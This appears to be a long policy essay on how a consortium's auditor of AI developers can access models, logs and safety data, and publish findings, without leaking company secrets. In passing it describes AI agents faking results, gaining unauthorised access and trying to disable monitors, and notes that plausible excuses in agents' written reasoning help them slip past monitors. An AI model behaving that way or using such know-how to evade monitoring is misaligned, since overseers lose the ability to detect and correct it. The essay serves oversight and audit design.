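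An auditor can fine-tune a model or read its activations without having its own copy of the weights. Charnock and colleagues describe interfaces that allow some of this work. The company could also run the auditor's probe itself, perhaps in a secure enclave, and return only a score. But a company that controls the machine could swap the answers, as the simulated developer did, so the auditor needs a way to verify which model it is testing.

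A company can usually withhold its model's architecture from the auditor, as Anthropic does with METR's team. The architecture may not stay entirely secret, because an evaluator who sees word probabilities can work out the model's size and some of its internal dimensions. Whether the auditor needs the training data is harder to decide, because nobody knows how much searching the data contributed to the success in the 2025 game. A reasonable compromise would be to let the auditor search the data on the company's premises when black-box tests raise a suspicion.

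A consortium has less room to limit an auditor's access to safety data than to any other confidential material. Calder's logs showed that its monitor ignored a cluster, which no amount of access to its model would have revealed. Many of the questions in a group report on safety practices can also be answered only from the records themselves, so the auditor has to see them.

| Audit question | Least access likely to answer it | Basis |
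|---|---|---|
| Does a classifier treat two groups differently? | Outputs, with enough queries | Experiment, on small classifiers |
| Did the company report the model's real answer? | Raw scores and hidden layers, including the one nearest the input | Experiment, on small classifiers; many swaps still go unnoticed |
| Is the model telling a familiar kind of lie? | One hidden layer near the output | Experiment, on four open models; unreliable for new kinds of lie |
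| Does the model have a hidden objective? | An interface that accepts raw text and half-written answers; then training data and internals if doubts remain | Experiments that conflict; the order is judgement |
| Is the model hiding a dangerous ability? | The right to fine-tune it | Experiment, one game with five models |
| What could the model do if its safeguards failed? | Queries to a version without safeguards, with chains of thought | Judgement |
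| How much agent activity does the monitor cover? | Raw logs and a full list of computing clusters | Judgement |
| Does the company follow its own release rules? | Decision records and staff interviews | Judgement |
| Is the company concealing a training run? | Complete, tamper-evident records of computing use | Judgement; the methods are not ready |

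## What stops an auditor carrying secrets from one company to another?

An auditor that reads Calder's raw logs on Monday may be reading Brook's on Thursday. It can assign different people to each company, keep the companies' files apart and restrict what those people work on next. Law firms, courts and inspectors have long used such rules. The rules reduce leaks but cannot prevent all of them, because people remember what they have read. Applying the rules too strictly also spoils the audit, since the point of a consortium is to compare companies.

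### Staff who know too much

The most basic protection is a non-disclosure agreement, in which the auditor's employee promises not to reveal what a company shows her or use it for anything except the audit. The company can sue if she breaks it. That threat probably does a lot to discourage gossip, but it does much less to stop her from using what she learned in a later job. Suppose she audits Arden and then joins Brook, and six months later Brook adopts a training method very like Arden's. Arden would have to prove that the idea came from her, which would be hard because Brook's own engineers were working on the same problem, and even if Arden won, Brook would still know the method.

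The auditor gives each company its own team, and no team can open another's files. Lawyers call this an ethical wall. Employees auditing one company can't reveal a competitor's secrets to it because they never see them.

But someone has to see the work of more than one team. Suppose Arden's team counts an agent as monitored if the monitor read any of its work, while Calder's team counts it only if the monitor read all of it. Even if both teams measured carefully, the average of their figures would be meaningless, and neither team could discover the problem alone.

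The auditor can fix most of this by agreeing definitions before anyone visits a company, then having two people compare the results on a standard form. If something looks odd, those two can ask Calder's team to check the logs again without opening the logs themselves. They are also the people a rival would most like to hire. The walls between teams make the audit more expensive, because the auditor needs more than twice as many people, but each person learns less. Eight people who each work at all four companies know 32 sets of company secrets between them, while four teams of four know only 16, plus whatever is on the forms.

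Waiting periods apply to staff who leave. *Section 5062.2* of the California Business and Professions Code (2023) bars an accountant who exercised significant judgement in auditing a listed company from taking a job there within 12 months of the audit report. Rules like this mainly discourage auditors from going easy on a future employer. In a consortium, they would also protect secrets, because an auditor who joins one member is joining a rival of the others she has examined. After a year, an old release date is no use to a rival, but a good training method may still be valuable.

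An auditor in California would struggle to use contracts to make departing staff wait before taking a new job, because state law voids most agreements that stop people from taking one. It could keep paying them for some months after cutting off their access, but that would be expensive for a nonprofit. Legislators could instead require the wait, as they did for accountants.

AI companies and evaluators have also discussed having company employees observe embedded evaluators at work, and barring those evaluators from working at another company at the same time, according to a source in the Reuters report carried by The Indian Express.

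An observer might catch an auditor photographing a screen, but not memorising what is on it. The observer would also learn which records had made the auditor suspicious, giving the company time to prepare an explanation. The observer's presence would give engineers another reason to keep safety worries to themselves.

If the ban on simultaneous work applies only to individuals, it is another form of separate teams, but if it applies to organisations, a consortium can't use a single auditor. The broader ban would already have caused a problem in summer 2026. OpenAI (2026) had brought in METR for the Hugging Face investigation, and weeks later Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced plans for METR to review incidents in which Claude models had taken unauthorised actions on real systems. Few organisations can do this work, so barring METR from serving both companies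 would have left one of them with a less experienced reviewer.

A ban on auditing two companies at once still lets an auditor leave Arden's office on Friday and start at Brook's on Monday, when she remembers the most about Arden. A gap of several months between companies would protect Arden better.

### How patent courts handle source code

Technology companies already let outsiders read their source code when they sue one another over patents. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which covers Silicon Valley, has a model set of rules for this, the *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents*. The two sides can adopt it or negotiate changes.

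Suppose Arden accuses Brook of infringing a patent. Arden's outside experts need to read Brook's code, but Arden's engineers must not see it. Brook puts the code on a secured computer that sits in a locked-down room and has no connection to the internet or any other machine. The experts can search the code but can't copy it onto a device. They can ask for printouts of the limited portions they need for court papers, but not just to avoid reading on a screen. They must lock the printouts away and may not scan them. Arden's side keeps a record of everyone who has inspected the code.

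Brook may watch the experts, but only to make sure that they don't record, copy or transmit the code. AI companies that want observers could accept the same limit. An auditor would then at least have grounds to object if an observer reported on the auditor's questions.

The order also lets Brook vet the experts. Arden must give Brook each expert's CV and a list of the expert's employers and professional clients over the past five years. Brook then has 14 days to object. If the dispute reaches a judge, Brook has to prove that the risk of harm outweighs Arden's need. The experts can't be past or present employees of either company or of a competitor. An auditor of AI companies would find this rule hard to meet, because many of the people who can examine frontier models learned how at a company that builds them.

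The most useful idea for AI is the order's optional "prosecution bar". It keeps anyone who has seen the most sensitive material from drafting or amending patent claims in that field until two years after the case ends. Claims are the sentences that define what a patent covers. Without the bar, someone who has read Brook's code could word Arden's next patent so that it covers what Brook is doing, perhaps without realising where the idea came from. Someone under the bar can still work for Arden and challenge other people's patents.

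The bar rules out a particular task but leaves the rest of a person's career open. An AI version might let the auditor's former employee join Brook's policy team immediately but keep her off its training runs for two years. She would find that easier to accept than a ban on working at Brook. But Arden would have to trust Brook to enforce the restriction. A lawyer's breach is easier to detect, because patent applications eventually become public and usually name the lawyers who filed them.

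Some courts have imposed tighter terms. eDiscoveryLaw's *EPL Holdings, LLC v. Apple, Inc* summarises a 2013 case in which the court approved a requirement that the other side's reviewers read code and take notes on an encrypted computer supplied by Apple. The court also banned mobile phones from the review, and Apple promised to provide a landline. Some lawyers and experts think the restrictions have gone too far. Software Litigation Consulting's *Source Code & Software Patents* observes that such orders are becoming more restrictive. It cites a 2012 article on "the overly-protective order", which covers rules such as allowing only handwritten notes.

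These orders show that fierce competitors will let outsiders read their code under supervision. They are weaker evidence that nothing leaks, since an expert may later reuse an idea without realizing it. A locked room is also an imperfect fit for AI audits, because the auditor may have to search millions of log entries, probably with its own AI tools, rather than just read code. The company would have to let those tools into the room, and the auditor would have to trust the company's machine to run them properly.

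Patent litigants can also ask a judge to settle disputes over what counts as secret. If Arden thinks Brook has marked harmless material as secret, it can challenge the label, and Brook has to justify it. The order prohibits indiscriminate labelling and warns that the court may penalise it. METR's embedded team at Anthropic, by contrast, can dispute a redaction only by objecting in public.

### How inspection secrets reached KPMG

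The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects American audit firms, works much like a consortium's auditor. It examines KPMG and its competitors in confidence and publishes only parts of its reports. It also conceals which audits it will inspect until shortly beforehand, so that firms can't revise the files first. Between 2015 and 2017, three people who worked at the PCAOB or had recently left told KPMG which audits the board had chosen.

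KPMG admitted the facts set out in *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The PCAOB had found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits in its 2013 inspections, and KPMG badly wanted better results. It hired Brian Sweet, an associate director who had worked on the PCAOB team that inspected KPMG. Before leaving the PCAOB in April 2015, Sweet copied that year's list of planned KPMG inspections and the criteria for choosing them. On his first day at KPMG, colleagues asked him about the plans over lunch. Sweet testified that David Middendorf, the partner in charge of audit quality, told him the next day to remember where his paycheck came from.

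The PCAOB makes a new list every year, so KPMG needed new sources. Sweet had a friend at the PCAOB, Cynthia Holder, who wanted to join him at KPMG. She sent him confidential material and got the job in August 2015. According to SEC Actions' *SEC, USAO Charge Six With Misappropriating PCAOB Data*, Holder had recused herself from KPMG matters while she sought the job. Recusal doesn't stop an inspector from passing on information she already has or can still access.

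The third source was Jeffrey Wada, who still worked at the PCAOB. He gave Holder selections from the 2016 list and then the list for 2017, after the PCAOB had passed him over for promotion. He called the 2017 list the "grocery list" and sent his CV at about the same time, according to trial evidence described in *Former KPMG Executive And Former PCAOB Employee Convicted Of Wire Fraud* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York).

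In 2016, KPMG staff secretly revised the working papers for audits on the PCAOB's inspection list, after the firm had already issued its opinions on the companies' accounts. KPMG's inspection results improved substantially, but they now partly measured how well the firm had prepared for inspection. An AI auditor keeps its test questions secret to avoid the same problem.

Sweet also passed on confidential information about a competitor, which is the kind of leak Arden fears most. In April 2016, while a KPMG partner was bidding for the audit of a Spanish bank, Sweet sent the partner the PCAOB's comments on another firm's audit of a different Spanish bank. The comments described specific things that firm had failed to test.

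The scheme ended because Sweet told another KPMG partner in early 2017 that one of the partner's audits was on the list. The partner reported this to her supervisor, and the matter reached KPMG's lawyers. The PCAOB's controls had not exposed the leak in nearly two years and might not have done so if the partner had kept quiet.

KPMG paid $50 million in a settlement that also covered cheating on internal training exams, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). Sweet accepted a bar on practising as an accountant before the SEC. The PCAOB later penalised KPMG's former vice chair of audit for failing to supervise his staff; he neither admitted nor denied the findings. Judges sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison, Wada to nine months and Holder to eight, according to the prosecutors' announcements *Former KPMG Executive Sentenced*,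 *Former PCAOB Employee Sentenced* and *Former PCAOB Inspections Leader And KPMG Executive Director Sentenced*.

None of the criminal convictions survived. In a separate case in 2022, a federal appeals court ruled that advance knowledge of a government agency's plans was not "property" under the fraud laws. Prosecutors then conceded that they had not shown that the PCAOB's information was property either (King & Spalding, *Second Circuit Remands Appeals of Former PCAOB Inspection Leader*, 2023). The government dropped the cases against Middendorf and Wada, and courts threw out the convictions of Holder and three others who had pleaded guilty. By then, Holder had served her sentence (Bloomberg Government, *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out*, 2024).

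The reversal matters less for some AI secrets than for others. Law360's *2nd Circ Drops Fraud Charges Against Ex KPMG Exec* quotes prosecutors conceding that the PCAOB's lists had value only in the "exercise of regulatory power". Arden's training method has obvious commercial value, so stealing it would probably be easier to prosecute. Someone who leaked a public auditor's test plan might escape a fraud conviction, even though the leak could ruin the audit.

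After the leak, the PCAOB banned its senior staff from joining the firms they inspect for a year after leaving (Haggerty, 2018, *PCAOB imposes one-year revolving door ban after alleged KPMG leak*). The ban would have made Sweet's list useless by the time he arrived at KPMG, but his knowledge of how the PCAOB chose audits would still have been useful. It would have done little to stop Wada, who leaked while he still worked at the PCAOB. To catch someone in his position, an auditor has to limit who can open its plans and record who does.

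### Computers that hold several companies' secrets

METR tries to restrict access in this way. Its staff assign information to one of six confidentiality levels, from public to siloed within METR, and put the level at the start of document and Slack channel names. Nobody can share a document outside METR without explicitly marking it for release. For work on an unreleased model, only the researchers on that evaluation can run the model or read its answers. They keep their changes to METR's testing code in a secret copy, presumably because the changes could reveal something about the model.

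METR also gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model they mean, because people who use the real name in private will eventually use it where others can overhear. They also call the model's developer the "playful-panda lab". New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

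METR's two security incidents in 2026 tested parts of this system. In March, an attacker stole an access key. The separation between projects limited the key to public models, but METR's monitoring was less effective, since the attacker used the key for three weeks.

METR gives three reasons nobody noticed. Its evaluations normally use so much computing that staff were used to strange errors and warnings about usage limits. Its dashboard didn't show everyone when the system was refusing requests because of heavy use. And because the developer had given METR free credits, no large bill arrived and METR had no way to cap spending on the key. Free access helps keep an auditor independent of company fees, but here it also removed the simplest warning. METR has since added spending alerts where it can, and now reviews the security of apps before researchers put them online.

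The separation failed in the May incident because sensitive model data had ended up in the database behind METR's public transcript viewer. Attackers using AI agents to search METR's systems for weaknesses probed the viewer's query system in passing. METR took it offline after learning of the campaign, then restored it a few days later without spotting the bug that exposed the data.

METR believes that nobody took sensitive data, for two reasons. Its security consultant, Calif, checked the findings on the March theft, and the attackers in May would have had to find the bug, then locate and download the transcripts, without triggering any error messages. This argument is reasonable, but METR is assessing its own breach. METR also showed its account to several AI companies before publication and made minor wording changes in response. It has since moved its public services onto separate infrastructure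 so that a mistake in one of them can't expose internal data.

A thief who breaks into a consortium's auditor once can steal from Arden, Brook, Calder and Dunne. Even an access key may let the thief run an unreleased model, or one with its safeguards off, without stealing the weights.

Sharing data with an auditor also creates a second place from which a company's secrets can leak. Suppose attackers have a 2 per cent chance each year of getting Arden's safety data from Arden, and an independent 3 per cent chance of getting it from the auditor. Their chance of getting it from at least one of the two is 1 − (0.98 × 0.97), or about 5 per cent, which is more than double the risk without the auditor. The real numbers are unknown, but an auditor with a few dozen staff will find it hard to match the security of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

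The best way for the auditor to reduce this risk is to store less data. If it works on each company's own machines and takes away only its findings, a thief who breaks into the auditor's systems gets far less. But the company can then watch or interfere with the auditor's work, unless the auditor has some way to verify what the machine is doing. Deleting raw data after each audit is cheaper, but it makes old findings harder to recheck if somebody disputes them.

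### Advice that gives away its source

Even with all of these controls, an auditor can reveal one company's secret by giving another company good advice. Suppose Arden has discovered that its monitor catches more misbehaving agents when it can't read their written reasoning, because plausible excuses in that reasoning often cause it to miss the misbehavior. The auditor learns this at Arden and then finds that Brook's monitor, which does read the reasoning, missed 18 of 40 staged attacks. The auditor could write any of the following in Brook's private report.

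| What the auditor tells Brook | What Brook learns about its rivals |
|---|---|
| Hide the agents' reasoning from your monitor, which will catch far more of them | The method, and that it works for somebody |
| Test whether your monitor does better without the reasoning | That a rival has probably tried this |
| Your monitor missed 18 of 40 attacks, and in 15 of those the agent had written a plausible excuse | Very little, since the finding comes from Brook's own system |

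The third version is usually the best. It describes Brook's fault precisely enough for Brook's engineers to work out a remedy, without revealing Arden's. The tests can also give Brook a hint if the auditor added attacks with plausible excuses only after visiting Arden. The auditor can avoid this by choosing its tests before it visits anyone and using the same ones at every company.

Brook may still want advice. METR tells its staff in its confidentiality policy to base comments about AI developers only on public information, and an auditor could apply the same rule to advice. It would have to cite a published paper, a standard or a company's public statement for every remedy it recommends. The auditor therefore couldn't tell Brook about Arden's method unless someone had already published it.

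This rule is easy to check, but it can still leak information. If researchers have published thirty ways to improve a monitor and the auditor recommends one, Brook can guess that the auditor has seen it work. The auditor could instead list every published method that addresses the fault, but then Brook wouldn't know which to use. The rule also holds back the companies that most need help, because the best methods may be unpublished.

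The auditor can ask Arden for permission to share a valuable safety method. Arden might agree, or it might publish the method itself and take the credit. If the method also makes Arden's agents cheaper to run, Arden will probably refuse, and a consortium would have to accept the refusal.

Auditors that also sell advice are more tempted to pass on secrets, because consultants earn much of their living by telling clients what works elsewhere. Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, according to The Indian Express. A company in Faculty's position would need an information barrier between its evaluators and the rest of the group, and it would be safer still if the evaluators gave no paid advice to any AI developer.

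An urgent flaw needs a different rule. Suppose the auditor discovers at Arden that one setting in a widely used programming tool turns monitoring off, and Brook uses the same tool. The auditor should test Brook for the flaw at once, or warn every member if it can't test them all quickly. Brook may guess that the warning came from a rival's audit, but that does Arden little harm once it has fixed the flaw.

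## When does a group total reveal one company's figure?

Even if an auditor's staff and computers leak nothing, its published report can give away a secret. Every company in the group knows its own figure and can subtract it from the total, so rivals may learn a good deal about one another from a total that reveals little to the public. Government statistical offices have dealt with this problem for decades, because a table of mining turnover in one region, for example, may cover only two or three firms. Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2025) say in the *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* that a disclosure occurs when someone learns something new about a person or organisation from released data. A close estimate of a company's figure can also count as a disclosure.

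Suppose the auditor of Arden, Brook, Calder and Dunne also counts incidents in which an AI agent overstepped its instructions. Over one quarter, Arden reports 40, Brook 25, Calder 10 and Dunne 5, and the auditor publishes only the total, 80. Arden wants to keep its 40 private because a rival's sales team could quote it without mentioning differences in monitoring. Arden's monitor covers 96 per cent of its agents' work and Dunne's covers 25 per cent, so Arden may simply be catching more incidents.

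| Who subtracts | What remains of the 80 | What they know about Arden |
|---|---|---|
| The public | 80 | At most 80 incidents |
| Dunne | 75 | At most 75 |
| Calder | 70 | At most 70 |
| Brook | 55 | At most 55 |
| Brook and Calder together | 45 | At most 45 |
| Brook, Calder and Dunne together | 40 | Exactly 40 |

Brook's limit of 55 is 37.5 per cent too high, which probably does Arden no great harm. If Brook and Calder pool their figures, their limit is only 12.5 per cent too high. *Magnitude tabular data*, a chapter of the same handbook, describes such coalitions as rather theoretical and names as a more likely culprit someone who already knows several companies' figures, such as a shared financial adviser. Both are plausible in AI. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already send each other warnings, and an engineer who moves from Calder to Brook may remember roughly how many incidents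 Calder had.

Computing the total cryptographically would hide the four figures even from the auditor, but Brook could still subtract its own 25 from the published 80.

### Three rules for withholding a total

Statistical offices test the figures behind a total before they publish it. *A multi-language toolkit for the semi-automated checking of research outputs* (2022) describes software that applies the three most common tests. In the formulas below, *X* is the total, *x*₁ is the largest figure from any one company, *x*₂ is the second largest, and so on.

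| Rule | The office withholds the total if | Result for the total of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum contributors | Fewer than *n* companies contribute (usually *n* = 3) | Passes, with four companies |
| Dominance, written (*n*, *k*) | *x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ > (*k*/100) × *X* | Fails at (2, 80), since Arden and Brook hold 81.25 per cent |
| p-percent | *X* − *x*₁ − *x*₂ < (*p*/100) × *x*₁ | Passes at *p* = 10, since 15 is more than 4 |

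The usual minimum is three because, with two contributors, each can work out the other's figure exactly. An office that expects three companies to share their figures with each other needs a minimum of five, which US antitrust guidance also once set for some exchanges between competitors. Some offices set higher minimums. *Flexible Approach for Statistical Disclosure Control in Geospatial Data* (2024) requires at least ten farms in each square on maps of farm statistics and enlarges any square that has fewer. An AI consortium can't enlarge a group to ten because there aren't that many frontier developers.

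The auditor also has to count companies rather than models or computing clusters, because a total covering thirty models may come from only a few developers. Statistical offices likewise combine the branches of one firm before applying their rules.

A dominance rule limits how much of the total can come from the largest few contributors. Limiting only the largest contributor's share is not enough to protect its figure. In an example from the handbook, two companies contribute 50,000 and 49,000 to a total of 100,000. The total passes a (1, 90) rule, which caps the largest contributor's share at 90 per cent, because the largest company contributes only half. But the second company can subtract its own figure from the total and estimate the largest company's figure to within 2 per cent.

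The p-percent rule directly addresses what Brook did. Brook's best upper estimate of Arden's figure is *X* − *x*₂, or 55. The error in that estimate is the smaller companies' combined contribution, which is 15 for Calder and Dunne. At *p* = 10, the error must be at least 10 per cent of Arden's 40, which is 4, so the auditor can publish the total.

The two rules disagree on this example because the dominance rule compares Brook's error of 15 with 20 per cent of the group total, which is 16, whereas the p-percent rule compares it with a percentage of Arden's own figure. They would still disagree if *p* were raised from 10 to match the dominance rule's 80 per cent. The handbook's formula for matching the rules, *p* = 100 × (100 − *k*)/*k*, gives *p* = 25 for *k* = 80, and the example passes at 25 as well, because 15 is more than 10. The p-percent rule is the better test because Arden cares how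 close a rival gets to its own figure, and the handbook recommends it for the same reason.

However, the plain p-percent rule assumes that Brook knows nothing about Calder's and Dunne's counts except that they can't be negative. Suppose Brook can use industry gossip and the safety documents they publish with their models to estimate their combined count of 15 to within 20 per cent. Brook can then work out that their combined count is between 12 and 18, so Arden's is between 37 and 43. This is within 3 of Arden's true count, closer than the 4 allowed, so the total of 80 is no longer safe.

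Statisticians call the version that allows for this the prior-posterior rule, or (*p*, *q*) rule. The office withholds the total if (*q*/100) × (*X* − *x*₁ − *x*₂) is less than (*p*/100) × *x*₁, where the second-largest contributor can guess the smaller ones to within *q* percent. With *q* = 20 and *p* = 10, the left side is 3 and the right side is 4, so the office withholds the total. Choosing *q* is difficult because the auditor has to guess what Brook already knows. If Calder and Dunne publish their own counts, Brook can work out Arden's exactly, even though Arden had no say in their decision.

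Offices keep the value of *p* secret, which the handbook calls absolutely essential. Suppose Brook knows that *p* is 10. If Arden had reported 51 incidents, Calder and Dunne would have had 4 between them, and the auditor would have withheld the total because 4 is less than 10% of 51. Since the auditor published the total, Brook can lower its upper limit for Arden's count from 55 to 50. A consortium would find it hard to keep *p* secret, because its members would probably want the rule written into their contracts. The auditor could choose a larger *p* to compensate.

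### Extra figures and later reports

Readers will want to know how much the companies differ, so the auditor may want to add that the lowest count was 5 and the highest 40. Subtracting these from the total leaves 35 for the other two companies. Brook has 25 of those, so it can work out that the other company has 10, and it now has all four figures. It doesn't know for certain which rival had which, but it can probably guess. The checking software described above does not report maximum or minimum values for this sort of reason.

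Percentages have a further weakness, because they can't exceed 100. If the auditor reported that monitoring coverage averaged 98 per cent across the four companies, readers would know that no company was below 92 per cent, because the four figures must add up to 392 and three companies can contribute at most 300.

Breaking the total down by type of incident creates the same problem. Suppose 48 of the 80 incidents involved faked results, 29 involved unauthorised access, and 3, all at Calder, were attempts to disable a monitor. If the auditor withholds only the 3, anyone can recover it by subtracting the other two figures from the total. The auditor therefore has to withhold a second figure as well, even if that figure is harmless on its own. Statisticians call this secondary suppression.

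Protecting individual companies' figures can mean withholding most of the statistics, even in enormous data sets. The Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages covers more than 10 million American workplaces. Webb, Protivash and colleagues (2025), in *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW*, report that the census's publishers suppress about 60 per cent of roughly 3.6 million statistics. With only four companies, an auditor would do better not to produce detailed tables at all.

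Later reports can also reveal a company's figure. If Dunne leaves and nothing else changes, the total drops from 80 to 75, and everyone who knows that Dunne left learns that it had 5 incidents. Usually the other figures will change too. If Arden rises to 44 and Brook falls to 22, the new total is 76, and the drop of 4 doesn't show what Dunne reported. But a careful auditor might restate the old total for the three remaining companies as 75 to make the comparison fair, and readers could then subtract 75 from the original 80 to get Dunne's exact figure.

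The auditor can start a new series when membership changes, without restating the old one, or it can round. Rounded to the nearest 20, both 80 and 75 become 80. Rounding is an established method, which ONS, the UK's statistics office, has used with a minimum threshold for census outputs. Dunne's departure also makes the three remaining companies easier to expose, because any two of them can combine their figures and work out the third's from an exact total.

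Figures from different publishers can combine in the same way. In the American employment census, states can release their own statistics alongside the federal ones. Webb and colleagues warn that someone could combine a federal release with one state's release to undo the protection of another state's data. An AI consortium runs this risk whenever a member publishes its own count or an evaluator publishes a separate report on one member.

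The auditor should therefore keep a list of everything published about the group and check each new figure against it before publishing. With four companies this isn't much work. The auditor already has all four figures, so it can do the same subtractions each rival could do.

### Findings in words

A sentence can disclose as much as a number. If the auditor writes that "one company lacks this safeguard", and that company is Dunne, Dunne learns that all three of its rivals have it. *Frequency tables*, another chapter of the handbook, calls this within-group disclosure. In its example, a table shows that one of six divorced people in an area works part time, so the part-time worker knows that the other five work full time.

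The other three companies have to identify Dunne by elimination. Arden knows that it has the safeguard itself, which leaves Brook, Calder and Dunne. If Brook and Calder have described their safeguards in published documents, Arden can attribute the finding to Dunne. If Arden has published too, Brook, Calder and any journalist can do the same. A minimum of three or five contributors would not prevent this, because the sentence is about a single company.

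"At least one company lacks this safeguard" is safer. Dunne can no longer conclude that its rivals all have it, and if Arden finds one company without it, Arden can't assume that company is the only one. The statement is still almost as useful to a legislator who wants to require the safeguard. But the auditor has to use the same phrase whether one company or three lack the safeguard, because switching to "most companies" would reveal the count again. The auditor also has to watch for changes between reports. If the spring report says at least one company lacks the safeguard, Dunne leaves in summer, and the autumn report says every company has it, readers will suspect that Dunne lacked it, perhaps unfairly.

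The fixed phrase makes an industry-wide failure look like one company's lapse. When all four companies lack a safeguard, the auditor should probably say so. METR, for example, said it knew of no company that imposed strict human oversight on its agents. This discloses something about every company but gives none an advantage over the others. The same argument doesn't work for a finding about model architecture, because the shared fact may be commercially valuable.

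### Adding noise

Differential privacy is a way of publishing a slightly wrong total so that nobody can tell much about any one record behind it. Let *M* be the method that turns the data into a published result. *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two data sets *D* and *D*′ that differ by one record, and any set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*].

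*Formally Private Definitions, Fundamental Mechanisms, and Algorithms* describes ε as the most disclosure risk the publisher will accept. At ε = 1, *e*^ε is about 2.7, so no result is more than 2.7 times as likely with a particular record as without it. The usual way to achieve this for a total is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls away on both sides. Its standard deviation is √2 × Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one record can change the total.

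The auditor has to decide what counts as one record. *Eyes on the Privacy Unit* describes this choice as at least as important as choosing ε, and it matters a great deal for a consortium.

If a record is one incident, Δ is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4, so the auditor might publish 79 or 82 instead of 80. Nobody can tell whether a particular incident is in the count, but Brook can still work out that Arden had at most about 55. If Dunne leaves and nothing else changes, the two published totals will differ by 5, give or take 2, so Dunne's figure is still fairly easy to estimate. For all 40 of Arden's incidents together, the guarantee weakens from *e* to *e*⁴⁰, or about 200 quadrillion, which is effectively no protection.

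If a record is a whole company, the auditor first has to cap each company's count, because otherwise one company could change the total by any amount. With a cap of 50 incidents, Δ is 50 and the noise added to the total of 80 has a standard deviation of about 71. The published figure would be wrong by more than 35 about half the time, and it would be negative about one time in ten.

A lower cap reduces the noise but distorts the total. With a cap of 10, the standard deviation is only about 14, but Arden's 40 and Brook's 25 each count as 10, so the total is 35 before the auditor adds any noise. *Privately Answering Queries on Skewed Data via Per Record Differential Privacy* (Seeman, Sexton and Pujol, 2023) describes the same problem in business statistics, using an example in which three shops employ 5, 5 and 10 people and a fourth employs 1,000. A high cap requires a lot of noise, but a low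 cap leaves most of the jobs out of the total.

Company-level protection fails here mainly because the group is so small. The noise depends on the cap and ε, so it is as large for 4,000 companies as for four. If 4,000 companies averaged 20 incidents each, their total would be 80,000, and an error of 71 would hardly matter. Privacy losses also add up over repeated reports. To keep ε at 1 over a year of quarterly reports, the auditor would have to use an ε of 0.25 for each, which raises the standard deviation to about 283.

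The auditor could choose a larger ε. At ε = 10, the noise around the total falls to about 7, but a result can be 22,000 times as likely with a company's data as without it. Large values are not unusual in practice. *Ted is writing things*, a blog on data privacy, lists values from 2 to 16 for several Apple features, but those values apply to one user's data for one day rather than everything a company reports.

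Webb and colleagues try to stop outsiders from estimating a business's employment too precisely, as a compromise between hiding one worker and hiding the whole business. They give the example of Disneyland Resort, which employs about 36,000 people. Hiding one worker would protect the business too weakly, while hiding the entire resort, which outsiders already know exists, would make regional statistics meaningless.

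In a simplified version for the consortium, the auditor would add enough noise to make Arden's 40 hard to distinguish from 30 or 50. At ε = 1, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 14. A reader would learn that the group had dozens of incidents rather than hundreds. This method doesn't hide which companies took part, but readers ought to know that anyway.

Webb and colleagues tested their more elaborate version on large employment data sets, not on groups of four. Seeman and colleagues instead give large contributors weaker protection, which Webb and colleagues consider hard to justify as policy. It would be even harder to justify in a consortium, because Arden would get the least protection for the most sensitive figure and could refuse to take part.

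Noise also makes a published figure harder for readers to interpret. An auditor that publishes 93 when it knows the answer is 80 will have to explain why. For a group this small, "between 50 and 100" is about as informative and avoids the deliberate error.

### What three to six companies can publish

The auditor can still publish useful findings if it gives up some precision, detail or speed.

| Output | Example | What a rival can still infer | What readers lose |
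|---|---|---|---|
| A broad range | "Between 50 and 100 incidents" | Brook knows that Arden had at most 75 | They can't tell whether incidents rose from 55 to 95 |
| Pooled incident types | "Agents most often faked results" | The most common type probably occurred at Arden, if rivals suspect that it supplied half the incidents | Rates, rare types and differences between companies |
| Delayed release | The exact total, a year later | The same limits as before, but for old models | A warning in time to act on it |
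| A fixed phrase | "At least one company lacks this safeguard" | A company that has the safeguard knows that at least one rival lacks it | Whether the problem is isolated or widespread |

The broad range is the best replacement for a total. The auditor should fix the ranges before it sees any figures, because a range drawn tightly around the total protects much less. The broad range also stays the same after Dunne leaves, since 80 and 75 both fall between 50 and 100.

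Pooled incident types are probably the most useful results for engineers and legislators, who need to know how agents misbehave more than how often. Much of the value of METR's collection of 44 incidents came from describing such types. The auditor can merge similar types and describe only those found at three or more companies. That protects Calder, whose agents were the only ones to attack their monitor, but it leaves out what may be the most alarming finding. If the danger is serious, the auditor should ask Calder for permission to describe it without identifying details.

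Delay works best for figures that lose their commercial value quickly, such as how heavily a company used a model it had not yet released. It gives less protection to a training method that is still useful a year later, or to a number that would embarrass the company. Delay also makes the report a poor warning system, since METR expected larger rogue deployments to become plausible within months. The auditor can address this by publishing warnings promptly and delaying only the counts.

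With three companies, the auditor should avoid exact totals, because any two can work out the third's figure by combining their own. Six companies with similar counts could usually publish an exact total, since even three of them working together would learn only the sum of the other three. But if one of the six had 70 of the 80 incidents and another had 5, the total would fail the p-percent rule at *p* = 10, because the remaining four companies' 5 incidents are fewer than the 7 required. With Arden, Brook, Calder and Dunne, the exact total passes only if Brook knows little about the two smaller companies, which is risky to assume in an industry where staff move often, so the range is the better choice.

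Companies can also waive their protection. Statistical offices sometimes publish a risky total if the companies it could expose agree, and a consortium's auditor could do the same for a figure that the public particularly needs. Arden's consent is enough only if Arden is the only company at risk. The auditor should ask each company before collecting the figures, because if a company refuses after seeing its own count, its rivals can probably guess that the count reflects badly on it.

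## Can data and weights be checked without handing them over?

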